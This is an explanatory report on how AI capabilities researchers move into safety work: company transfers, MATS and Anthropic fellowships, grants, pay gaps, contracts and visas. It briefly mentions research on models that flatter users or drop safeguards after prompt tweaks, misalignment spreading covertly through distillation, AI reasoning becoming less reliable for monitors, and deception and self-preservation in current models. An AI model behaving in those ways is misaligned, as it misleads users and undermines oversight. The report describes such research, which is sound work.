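OpenAI may have been cutting safety staff elsewhere. The Financial Times reported that in July the company broke up the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times was right, the company dissolved an expert group shortly before it needed more safety work. The members may have continued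 similar work in other teams, so the report alone doesn't show that the total effort fell.

### Superalignment and its promised computing power

OpenAI had tried a more ambitious transfer in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team and gave it four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the best-known capabilities researchers, led the team with Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research there. Some members were already on OpenAI's alignment team, and others transferred from elsewhere in the company.

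OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years. Because the amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 500 two years later, the promised 20 units would be 4% of the new total.

In its first months, the team studied whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. For a paper published in December 2023, it used a model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of the people and trained GPT-4 on that model's answers, many of which were wrong. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with an improved training method it performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on similar problems.

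Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised 20%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

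OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, which it said would integrate safety more deeply into its research. This can work well, since a safety researcher who sits beside the people training a model may hear about problems earlier. But the members lost a shared budget and two senior leaders who could argue for it.

The two leaders' careers suffered little. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research, and Sutskever soon founded a new company. A less famous engineer who had left a capabilities team for Superalignment would have had fewer options and less than a year's record in the new field.

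OpenAI's promise of computing power for the team was weak partly because outsiders couldn't check it. The company could have published how much the team received each quarter, or asked an auditor to confirm it. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 may be harder to neglect, because the company requires it for all reinforcement learning that uses tools on models above a certain capability. Staff can't skip the monitoring without breaking a rule for the training itself.

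Companies can also change their rules. Before its 2026 delay, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training on its own if necessary. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors carried on, according to Futurism. The later delay shows that a company can choose to slow down without such a rule, but people who changed jobs because of a voluntary policy have little protection if the company drops it.

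### Earlier reorganizations at Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2024, Google DeepMind combined its existing safety teams into a new AI Safety and Alignment organization and added groups of generative AI researchers and engineers. Google would not tell TechCrunch how many people it planned to hire. This was a lasting reorganization, whereas Anthropic's second transfer was at least partly a response to a delay.

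Meta moved people in the opposite direction. In November 2023, The Information reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the team's members to a group building generative AI products. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible development. They presumably kept their salaries and many of their skills, just as someone moving into safety would. In-house transfers are inexpensive for a company in either direction, so they are easy to arrange and reverse.

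### How much the transfers reduce risk

Moving capabilities staff to safety work could reduce risk by slowing the development of dangerous AI. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would erase about half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled how long the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

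Only the large pretraining run is delayed. Smaller experiments continue and can improve the run when it starts. Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept this up throughout the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, Lifland's group expects that full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they depend on a model of events that have not happened yet. The comparison between the two measures is more useful, and it suggests that limiting how a company uses its new models slows AI more than delaying one training run.

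The estimate of 2 to 3 days counts the delayed run but not what the transferred staff might achieve. More than 100 experienced engineers could help a lot with a problem that has a clear solution, such as isolating training systems from the internet, but they might help little with one that nobody yet knows how to solve. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that is smarter than people. On that view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

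Amodei's argument that a careful company can improve its rivals' behavior relies partly on recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then become more interested in the practice. If capabilities researchers began choosing Anthropic because it lets people move into safety, OpenAI and Google would have a reason to offer the same. This would be good for the researchers even if it did little for safety.

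Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks that Anthropic, by competing with other companies, also pushes them to develop AI faster. Amodei's evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own recruiting experience, so it is hard to tell how much rivals changed because of Anthropic. OpenAI's August slowdown had its own causes and came before Anthropic's delay.

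The companies also need safety work in order to keep developing AI. To catch bad behavior, they read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* describes an argument by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. If researchers can't tell what their systems are doing, it becomes harder to justify making them more powerful.

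This gives a company a selfish reason to put good people on safety, and probably makes their jobs more secure. It also means the transferred staff may help the company resume capabilities work sooner. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, so an engineer who moves from reinforcement learning to such filters may help Anthropic release models sooner.

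### The dispute over safety work that advances capabilities

*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, so the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. It also argues that safety gave the three leading companies a justification for pushing ahead.

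Some of the field's history supports the argument. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei worked at OpenAI, where he and other safety researchers helped train a series of increasingly large language models. The last, with 1.5 billion parameters, was one of the largest in the industry at the time. Amodei's team also developed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. Companies could use these laws to predict what they would gain from a bigger model, which gave them a reason to build one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is another example.

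It is hard to know how much later these advances would have come without safety researchers. Others were also training larger models, and someone else might have found the scaling laws within a year or two. But the examples are important enough that a researcher can't assume work done for safety will mainly improve safety.

For someone who considers capabilities research harmful, the effect of a transfer depends on whether the company fills the vacancy and how much the new work helps capabilities. For example, an engineer who contributed 10 units of capabilities progress a year might still contribute 3 as a side effect of safety work.

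| Share of the old work the company replaces | Capabilities progress lost | Side effect of the safety work | Net change in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | +1 |

In the last case, capabilities advance slightly faster after the engineer moves to safety, though the transfer could still be worthwhile if the safety benefits were large enough. The figures are invented. Rojas does not report whether Anthropic is replacing the people it moved. A company that hires quickly would be closer to the last case than the first, except during a pause, when there is less work for replacements to do.

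The main reply is that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that if a company botches a major training run or misses an important new method, it loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. Bowman therefore considers staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority until AI becomes transformative, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding.

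How convincing this reply is depends on the task. Only people with access to an unreleased model can test it for dangerous abilities or build detectors that read its internal activity. The research on removing biological weapons material from training data, by contrast, used models small enough to train from scratch. The reply is also an argument for access, which a company can have without leading the industry. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that a company that is behind can still draw rivals toward better practice, although less powerfully.

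Engineers who move to safety work within a frontier company also stay close to their old work. Their employer can still draw on most of their former skills, as with the weapons designers who joined Stockpile Stewardship. An engineer who wants to limit their contribution to capabilities can still choose carefully among safety tasks. Protecting weights from theft, unlike work on reward hacking, doesn't make a model more capable. But even that task indirectly supports capabilities work at Anthropic, which wanted better protection for its weights before it would start the next pretraining run.

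## Fellowships and grants for people entering AI safety

A capabilities researcher can transfer in-house only if the employer has safety work to offer. Those who can't transfer, or who want to leave the company, often enter the field through a fellowship, which gives them a stipend, a mentor and a few months to complete a research project. MATS, a nonprofit program based in Berkeley and London, had 631 alumni when it opened applications for winter 2027. Anthropic runs a smaller program, and some funders give money directly to people who are changing careers.

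### From application to extension

MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 fellowship on September 6, 2026. Its MATS application page and program announcements describe these steps:

1. Applicants describe their background, answer a few questions and name two references. They also take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.
2. In the empirical track, the largest, they take one or two further tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Those who pass choose research "streams", each led by one or more mentors.
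3. Mentors review the applications to their streams, often with an interview or another work test. MATS makes offers in November, using both the mentors' and the applicants' rankings.
4. Fellows spend 12 weeks on research, from January 19 to April 10. MATS pays them $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows also get up to $16,000 a month for computing.
5. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to 12 months at $7,680 a month. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. More than 80% of those who apply succeed, and MATS has put the share of all fellows who continue at about 75%.

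Unlike laid-off defense workers, applicants can keep their jobs until the winter. But fellows then have to quit or persuade their employers to grant three months' leave, with no guarantee of a safety job afterward.

Most applicants never face that choice. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied in summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. It is part of an unsigned analysis of the program's records that appears to be largely AI-generated. Some of the commentary contradicts the tables, so the simple counts deserve more trust than the interpretation.

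### How an experienced engineer would score

MATS used language models to grade the summer applications. For the empirical track, it combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Relevance was 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

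Suppose a reinforcement learning engineer scores 80 out of 100 for research, 88 for technical skills and 70 for soft skills. A recent graduate who has done some safety research scores 75, 71 and 70.

| Applicant | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, direct experience | 1.00 | 81 |
| Engineer, adjacent experience | 0.85 | 75 |
| Graduate, direct experience | 1.00 | 73 |
| Engineer, distant experience | 0.60 | 65 |

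The engineer ranks above the graduate unless the grader considers capabilities work far from the chosen stream, so engineers have another reason to apply for the safety tasks closest to their current work.

The score only helped decide who reached the mentors, who then ranked 189 of the remaining 804 people. References from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than other kinds of references, according to the overview by MATS (2026), but a capabilities researcher may not have one. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes a researcher who had recently vetted applicants to a new team and found it "so much easier" to take someone already known.

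Selection is also noisy. In three earlier cohorts, a commercial coding test helped predict who got in but not how highly mentors later rated their work. All the application data together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone would be bad at safety research.

### Four months at Anthropic

The Anthropic Fellows program lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 in total, according to University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Each fellow also has about $15,000 a month for computing. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Anthropic first reviews the application and checks references, then holds technical assessments and interviews, and finishes with a research discussion. Successful applicants find a project and a mentor through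 a matching process. The possible mentors for 2026 included Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team (Anthropic).

Fellows mostly use open-source models and publicly available services instead of Anthropic's internal systems. This makes their work easier to publish, but an engineer whose main skill is running training across thousands of chips will have little chance to use it.

One fellowship project was close to ordinary model training. Fellows studied what happens when a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher" model, a common way to transfer abilities. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for owls but produced only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior spread the same way, even after careful filtering, but only when the two models shared a base model.

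In one earlier cohort of Anthropic's fellowship, more than 80% of fellows produced papers. More than 35% of past fellows later worked full-time on safety at Anthropic, and the company helped others do so elsewhere (Anthropic). The hiring figure is unusually useful because a company knows whom it has hired. But the program also serves as a four-month job trial, and Anthropic might have hired some of the fellows anyway.

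Built In describes the intended candidates as people who haven't published, haven't found the right mentor or are moving from a related technical field. In late 2026, Anthropic opened a separate Residency aimed at more senior people: professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Residents get a mentor and time for self-study (Anthropic).

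The Residency removes much of the financial sacrifice for someone senior, at least while it lasts. It does not require a background in machine learning, so capabilities researchers may compete with physicists and mathematicians for places. Anthropic says it wants people who hope to make AI safe and beneficial, but the program's stated goal is for residents to be able to continue in "AI research", which could include capabilities work.

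### Grants to individuals

A career-transition grant pays for a person's time without requiring them to join a program. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has offered these grants to people at any career stage. The grants have covered graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and time spent exploring a new career.

A grant with few conditions is more flexible than a fellowship. An engineer with children in school could study from home, and someone who already has a collaborator could start at once instead of waiting for the next cohort. But the recipient has to find a mentor, get access to computing and look for a job alone. The emergency grants to Russian scientists also had few conditions, but those scientists already had laboratories and colleagues.

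Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 toward groups working on the transition to powerful AI. That total includes nonprofits and universities as well as individual researchers, so it is a poor guide to how much help career changers received. Judging whether the grants help people move into safety work would require funders to report how many recipients had found safety jobs a year or two later, and what work they did before the grant.

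### Longer and better paid than the courses of the 1990s

MATS's first phase is about as long as a typical retraining course under EDWAA, the federal program for laid-off workers. The two programs differ mainly in how long their support lasts.

| Program | Length | Income during it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDWAA courses | Usually 9–12 weeks | Unemployment benefits, if any remained | Help looking for a job |
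| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Paid extension for about 75% |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | No guaranteed job |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Full-time safety work at Anthropic for more than 35% |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 a year equivalent | Possible job at Anthropic or elsewhere |

A MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension receives about $65,000 over nine months, almost the same as an Anthropic fellow receives in four months. In 1995, EDWAA spent $5,620 for each participant who found work, or very roughly $12,000 in 2026 money, which is less than MATS spends on the 12-week stipend alone.

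Many defense workers had to stop retraining because their benefits ran out before they finished, and the longer support addresses this problem. It also gives newcomers time to learn a new subject. If a newcomer works at half speed for the first four months, a 12-week fellowship ends before they are fully productive, while adding a six-month extension gives them about five months at full speed.

The students differ even more than the courses. EDWAA had to help almost anyone who had lost a job, whereas MATS turned away about 94% of its applicants in summer 2026. MATS graduates would probably do better in the job market than EDWAA's even if their training were no more useful.

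### Where the fellows went

MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. It doesn't define safety work alongside the 75% figure or explain how it tracked alumni. The figure is plausible, but it is unclear whether it includes people still living on stipends or research grants.

In an older survey, from 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs about their careers, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reported the combined 78% as its main result.

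The people who didn't reply could change that result considerably. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were in alignment work. The true share could therefore range from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were in alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

Independent researchers' circumstances also vary widely. One alumnus might have a two-year grant and several collaborators, while another might be living on savings after failing to find a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

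A few alumni moved into capabilities work. One of the 72 people in the survey's statistics (1.4%) reported doing so, and MATS later listed three people from the same programs who had chosen that answer. One described the work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third supported safety startups at an incubator (MATS). There are too few cases to estimate how common this is, but they show that people trained for safety can end up in the jobs that others want to leave.

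A newer survey from 2025 had 123 respondents but is harder to use. MATS describes it as skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and gives no response rate. In the written summary, the share working at AI safety organizations is 50 to 80% or more across cohorts, but in the accompanying table it is 83 to 100%.

The survey is more useful for showing what alumni thought they gained. Thirty-two alumni said they gained research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A capabilities researcher may need fewer technical skills than a recent graduate, but could still benefit a lot from the connections and the reference.

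### What would have happened without the fellowship

None of these figures shows how many people entered safety because of the program. Suppose 75 out of 100 fellows end up in the field, but 60 would have done so anyway. The program would then have added 15 people, though some of the other 60 might do better or faster work because of the training.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. But people find it difficult to judge what they would have done otherwise, and alumni may be generous toward a program that paid them and introduced them to their friends.

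Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has argued that many fellows' alternatives are worse than critics suppose. Without such programs, Kidd wrote, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. Kidd also said that many rejected applicants were very proficient and had no better options, and that an independent evaluation would be preferable to an internal one.

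Those rejected applicants could supply the missing comparison. In summer 2026, MATS used mentors' rankings to make offers to 126 people and put another 63 on a waiting list. A researcher could follow both groups for two years and compare how many were working in safety, much as Ganguli compared Soviet scientists on either side of a cutoff. Applications only weakly predict later performance, which suggests that people just above and below the line are often similar, and that would make the comparison fairer.

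The comparison would still be rough. If 75% of those with offers and 55% of those on the waiting list ended up in safety, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. A gap of 10 points would be difficult to distinguish from chance. Some people on the list might also get in later. About 26% of the summer applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

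### Mostly people early in their careers

MATS has mainly served people near the start of their careers. In its winter 2023–24 program, 48% of participants were still studying for a degree (MATS). Of the alumni in the 2024 survey, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD.

The applicants may have become somewhat more qualified since then. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, although the accompanying text describes a decline. It then gives only 8% for summer 2026, but that figure is probably unreliable because the education categories for that cohort add up to just 75%.

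These breakdowns cover education but not previous jobs, so the share of fellows who had worked on capabilities or held a senior post anywhere is unknown. Doctorates are a poor proxy for either kind of experience, because a 25-year-old with a master's degree may have spent three years on a pretraining team, and someone with a new PhD in philosophy may never have trained a model.

Without this information, nobody can tell whether the 75% figure applies to experienced engineers. They might find safety jobs more easily because they can already work independently, but they might also be more likely to return to capabilities work, since their old employers would probably take them back.

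One alumnus in the 2024 survey, who had left a job as a machine-learning engineer, thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying. The old job had involved harder technical problems, while MATS work was faster and higher-level. For a researcher with ten years of experience, losing this technical depth could matter more than the stipend.

### Plenty of mentors, less of their time

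MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, or about three participants per mentor. By summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or just over one fellow per mentor. Several mentors may share a stream, so fellows may get less individual attention than the second ratio suggests.

Applications have grown faster, rising about twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer. MATS has responded by moving to three cohorts a year (MATS), which adds places without requiring every mentor to take more fellows at once.

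A fellowship mentor may have little time to give. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 72% described mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, but 82% said the same of their peers. The less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less experience. Researchers with the most relevant experience often have demanding jobs at AI companies, and mentoring takes time away from their own work.

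Fellows also need supervisors after the fellowship, and hiring managers already report a shortage of them. A program that turns 100 more students into junior researchers each year could make that shortage worse at first. An experienced capabilities researcher could help ease it after learning AI safety, so fellowships have a reason to reserve some places for such researchers even if they need less training.

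### Fewer junior posts at Anthropic

AI is also taking over some of the tasks that organizations used to give beginners. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that the company's employees directed were working six hours for every hour worked by a person.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures showing that, since early 2025, the junior share of new technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% and the junior share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%.

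Because Anthropic tripled in size, a smaller share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. If its technical staff also tripled, for example from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. The junior share of new hires is a better guide for someone applying now. It fell by two-thirds, so the company must be hiring fewer juniors than before unless its total technical hiring has at least tripled.

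Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, staff surveys, data on AI use, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior staff numbers also grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work.

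This is reasonable evidence that AI played a part, but it doesn't show how large a part. A famous company with money to spend can attract more senior candidates, which would lower the junior share even if AI had changed nothing. Anthropic also sells the agents in question. Shortly before the company's expected stock market listing, outside researchers questioned the motives for the study and how it was framed, in comments to the Guardian summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

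The study covers technical work in general, so junior safety jobs may have held up better or worse. But much of a beginner's work in safety is similar, such as writing test cases, running experiments and fixing code. Performance engineers, whose work overlaps with that of inference teams, were among the most affected. One interviewee said that what the team needed changed almost overnight.

Beginners may also be learning less from their colleagues. In an earlier account of work at Anthropic, staff said they now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask one another. One noticed that junior people asked questions less often. A new safety researcher may get quicker answers from Claude but miss learning how an experienced colleague chooses a research question.

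Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were emphasizing autonomy and judgment more, and specialist knowledge and implementation less. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people increasingly have to decide which output to read. MATS expects fellows to work much more independently during the extension than in the first 12 weeks, so the extension is probably better preparation for these jobs. A senior capabilities researcher who already has that judgment may need only enough time to learn which safety questions are worth asking.

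## Researchers who moved on their own: pay, contracts and the choice to stay or leave

Fellowships mostly take people early in their careers, so fellowship records contain little evidence of what an established capabilities researcher gives up by moving into safety. A few such researchers have publicly described their decisions. They are unusually successful, and someone who left and then struggled to find work would have less reason to write about it.

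### A professor who changed subject

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, began research in 1986 and helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but did not change his research direction, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

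He changed his mind because of ChatGPT, within months of its release in late 2022. He had spent more than two years on a training method that might supply the deliberate reasoning ChatGPT still lacked, and he realized that human-level AI could be much closer than he had thought. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio found it hard to accept what followed from this. He writes that researchers want to believe their work does good, so they tend to dismiss the possibility that it is dangerous. He thinks he had been "looking the other way" himself. Better pay for safety work would not remove that obstacle to moving.

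His job changed more slowly than his views. In March 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, to spend more time on safety and international governance, according to Mila (2025). A few months later he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI away from commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $30 million from philanthropic donors.

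Yoshua Bengio's profile on the website of the research group FAR.AI lists him as a full professor and LawZero's scientific director. He therefore kept his university post, and a reputation that must have helped him raise money. Professors can usually change subject without asking an employer, which few engineers can do.

### An engineer who stayed at Google

Alex Irpan joined Google DeepMind's AI safety team in the summer of 2024 after eight years in robotics at Google (Irpan, 2024).

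Some of Irpan's reasons for moving to safety work had little to do with danger. Irpan had been on the robotics team longer than its last three managers and wanted a change. Robotics was also shifting from reinforcement learning, Irpan's favorite approach, to training robots to imitate people. Irpan thought there was about a 2% chance that AI would "wreck everything", which seemed high enough to make the problem worth working on, but did not describe robotics research as harmful.

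Irpan took the prospect of losing specialized skills seriously. Another researcher had decided to stay in robotics because specialists there have an advantage over people with general machine-learning skills. Irpan expected some robotics experience to carry over and planned to choose projects that used it. Safety research had also become easier to enter. Irpan had found it too theoretical to be appealing in the early 2010s, but by 2024 much of it was experimental.

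Irpan gave up seniority in a field that had taken eight years to learn. Because Irpan kept the same employer, as in the in-house transfers of 2026, any unvested shares were probably safe. Irpan also had savings or other support, and wrote of having "enough of a safety net to be okay if I bomb out." Irpan warned in the post that the move might not be permanent, but was still at Google two years later. By then Irpan had co-written research on models that flatter their users or drop their safeguards after small changes to a prompt.

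### Two who moved on again

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led much of the reinforcement learning work behind ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying in a public post that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. He left Anthropic about six months later and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a startup that builds AI models. It is unclear whether alignment work disappointed him or the new job was just more attractive. Someone that well known can move into or out of safety work without losing much standing, so a move into safety may not be permanent.

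Jacob Coxon gave up more when he quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI in September 2026, four months after joining from OpenAI. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon therefore left with no Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

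Coxon's case is better evidence of what someone can lose by leaving than of how well skills carry over to safety work. Mills calls him a researcher but doesn't say whether he worked on capabilities, and Coxon has gone into campaigning rather than a technical safety job. In November he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

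### What it would cost to close half the pay gap

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest over several years. People who leave keep what has vested and lose the rest.

Salaries alone are high, reaching the equivalent of $500,000 a year at Anthropic's Residency. Shares can be worth much more. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000, and the UK's AI Security Institute advertised research jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000. Computer science professors at large American universities often earn around the US civil service limit. The better-funded safety nonprofits pay more than that but can't offer shares. These figures cover different jobs and years, so the comparison is rough.

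Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company for a safety nonprofit. All of the following are assumptions:

- The company pays a salary of $400,000.
- Another $600,000 in shares vests each year.
- The nonprofit pays $250,000 and offers no shares.
- Pay and share prices stay the same for two years.
- Taxes and benefits make no difference.

The yearly gap is then

$400,000 + $600,000 − $250,000 = $750,000

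Moving from a capabilities job that pays $1 million a year to a safety job would cut a researcher's pay by 75%, a far bigger loss than laid-off aerospace workers suffered in the long run, though the researcher would still earn $250,000. A funder who wanted to close half of the gap would pay $375,000 a year, or $750,000 over two years, which would raise the researcher's pay to $625,000 a year while the support lasted.

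The result depends mostly on the shares. The table also shows the gap for a public institute, assuming it pays $190,000. Each one-year gap in the table is also the total the funder would pay to cover half the gap for two years.

| Shares vesting each year | Gap at the nonprofit | Gap at the public institute |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| $300,000 | $450,000 | $510,000 |
| $600,000 | $750,000 | $810,000 |
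| $1,500,000 | $1,650,000 | $1,710,000 |

Raising a public institute's salaries to match a nonprofit's would make little difference to someone with a large share award. If the company would have raised the researcher's total pay by 20% in the second year, the funder's bill in the main example would rise from $750,000 to $850,000.

Paying for 40 such researchers would have used all of LawZero's first $30 million. A donor may also hesitate to pay someone $375,000 a year on top of a salary when their new colleagues earn $250,000 for the same work. A researcher who joined a company early may already own enough shares to need no help. The money would make more difference to someone who joined recently, has a family to support and owns few vested shares.

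Choosing the right departure date can also save a researcher a lot of money. If $600,000 vests each year, someone who waits until the six-month mark would keep $300,000 that they would lose by leaving a day earlier.

### Contracts and visas

American employees can usually quit without notice, while British contracts often require one to three months' notice. Some contracts have a non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California, where most of the large American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce these clauses. British courts enforce them if the terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes lasting up to a year, during which the company kept paying them. A university or government institute would rarely count as a rival, but a nonprofit that trains its own models might.

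Confidentiality duties normally continue after someone leaves a company. A former pretraining engineer can use general skills in a new job but not the old company's unpublished methods, so less expertise carries over than one would expect from how similar the tasks are.

Confidentiality can also keep people from explaining why they left. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote an open letter about this, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid risk-related criticism.

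OpenAI's terms had been particularly harsh. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares. Two years later, Coxon publicly criticized the leading AI companies while he owned OpenAI shares. Under the old terms, that criticism would have been a big financial risk.

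For foreign researchers in the United States, a visa can matter more than money. Many hold an H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer. If they quit, they have up to 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country. They can avoid the deadline by having the new employer file the paperwork before they quit, but a small nonprofit may never have done this. A grant for self-study doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't come with an employer. An in-house transfer usually avoids it.

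### Jobs outside the companies

The next table compares four kinds of employer. The matches with capabilities work are judgments based on what the jobs involve.

| Destination | Closest capabilities work | Access to unreleased models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Reinforcement learning, especially building tests | Often, by agreement with companies | Low pay, and citizenship or security rules |
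| Independent evaluators | Reinforcement learning and inference | Sometimes, including work inside a company | The company controls what they can see |
| Nonprofits that train models | Pretraining | Rarely | Less computing power than a large company |
| Universities | Research with a long horizon | Rarely | Little computing power and slow hiring |

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Geoffrey Irving joined the UK institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. US government jobs are usually open only to citizens, which rules out many researchers on visas.

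Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, now do some of their work inside AI companies, with internal models and data. Researchers who take these jobs give up company shares but keep some access to the most advanced systems. This partly answers the argument that safety researchers have to work for a leading company to get that access. But the company can withdraw it, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

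LawZero is becoming a bigger option for researchers moving into safety work. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). It will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The extra computing power should make it more attractive to pretraining engineers. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio presents the group as a response to deception, hacking and self-preservation in current models. But LawZero is also trying to build advanced AI, so a researcher who objects to any advance in capabilities would need to look closely at the project.

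### The employees' letter of July 2026

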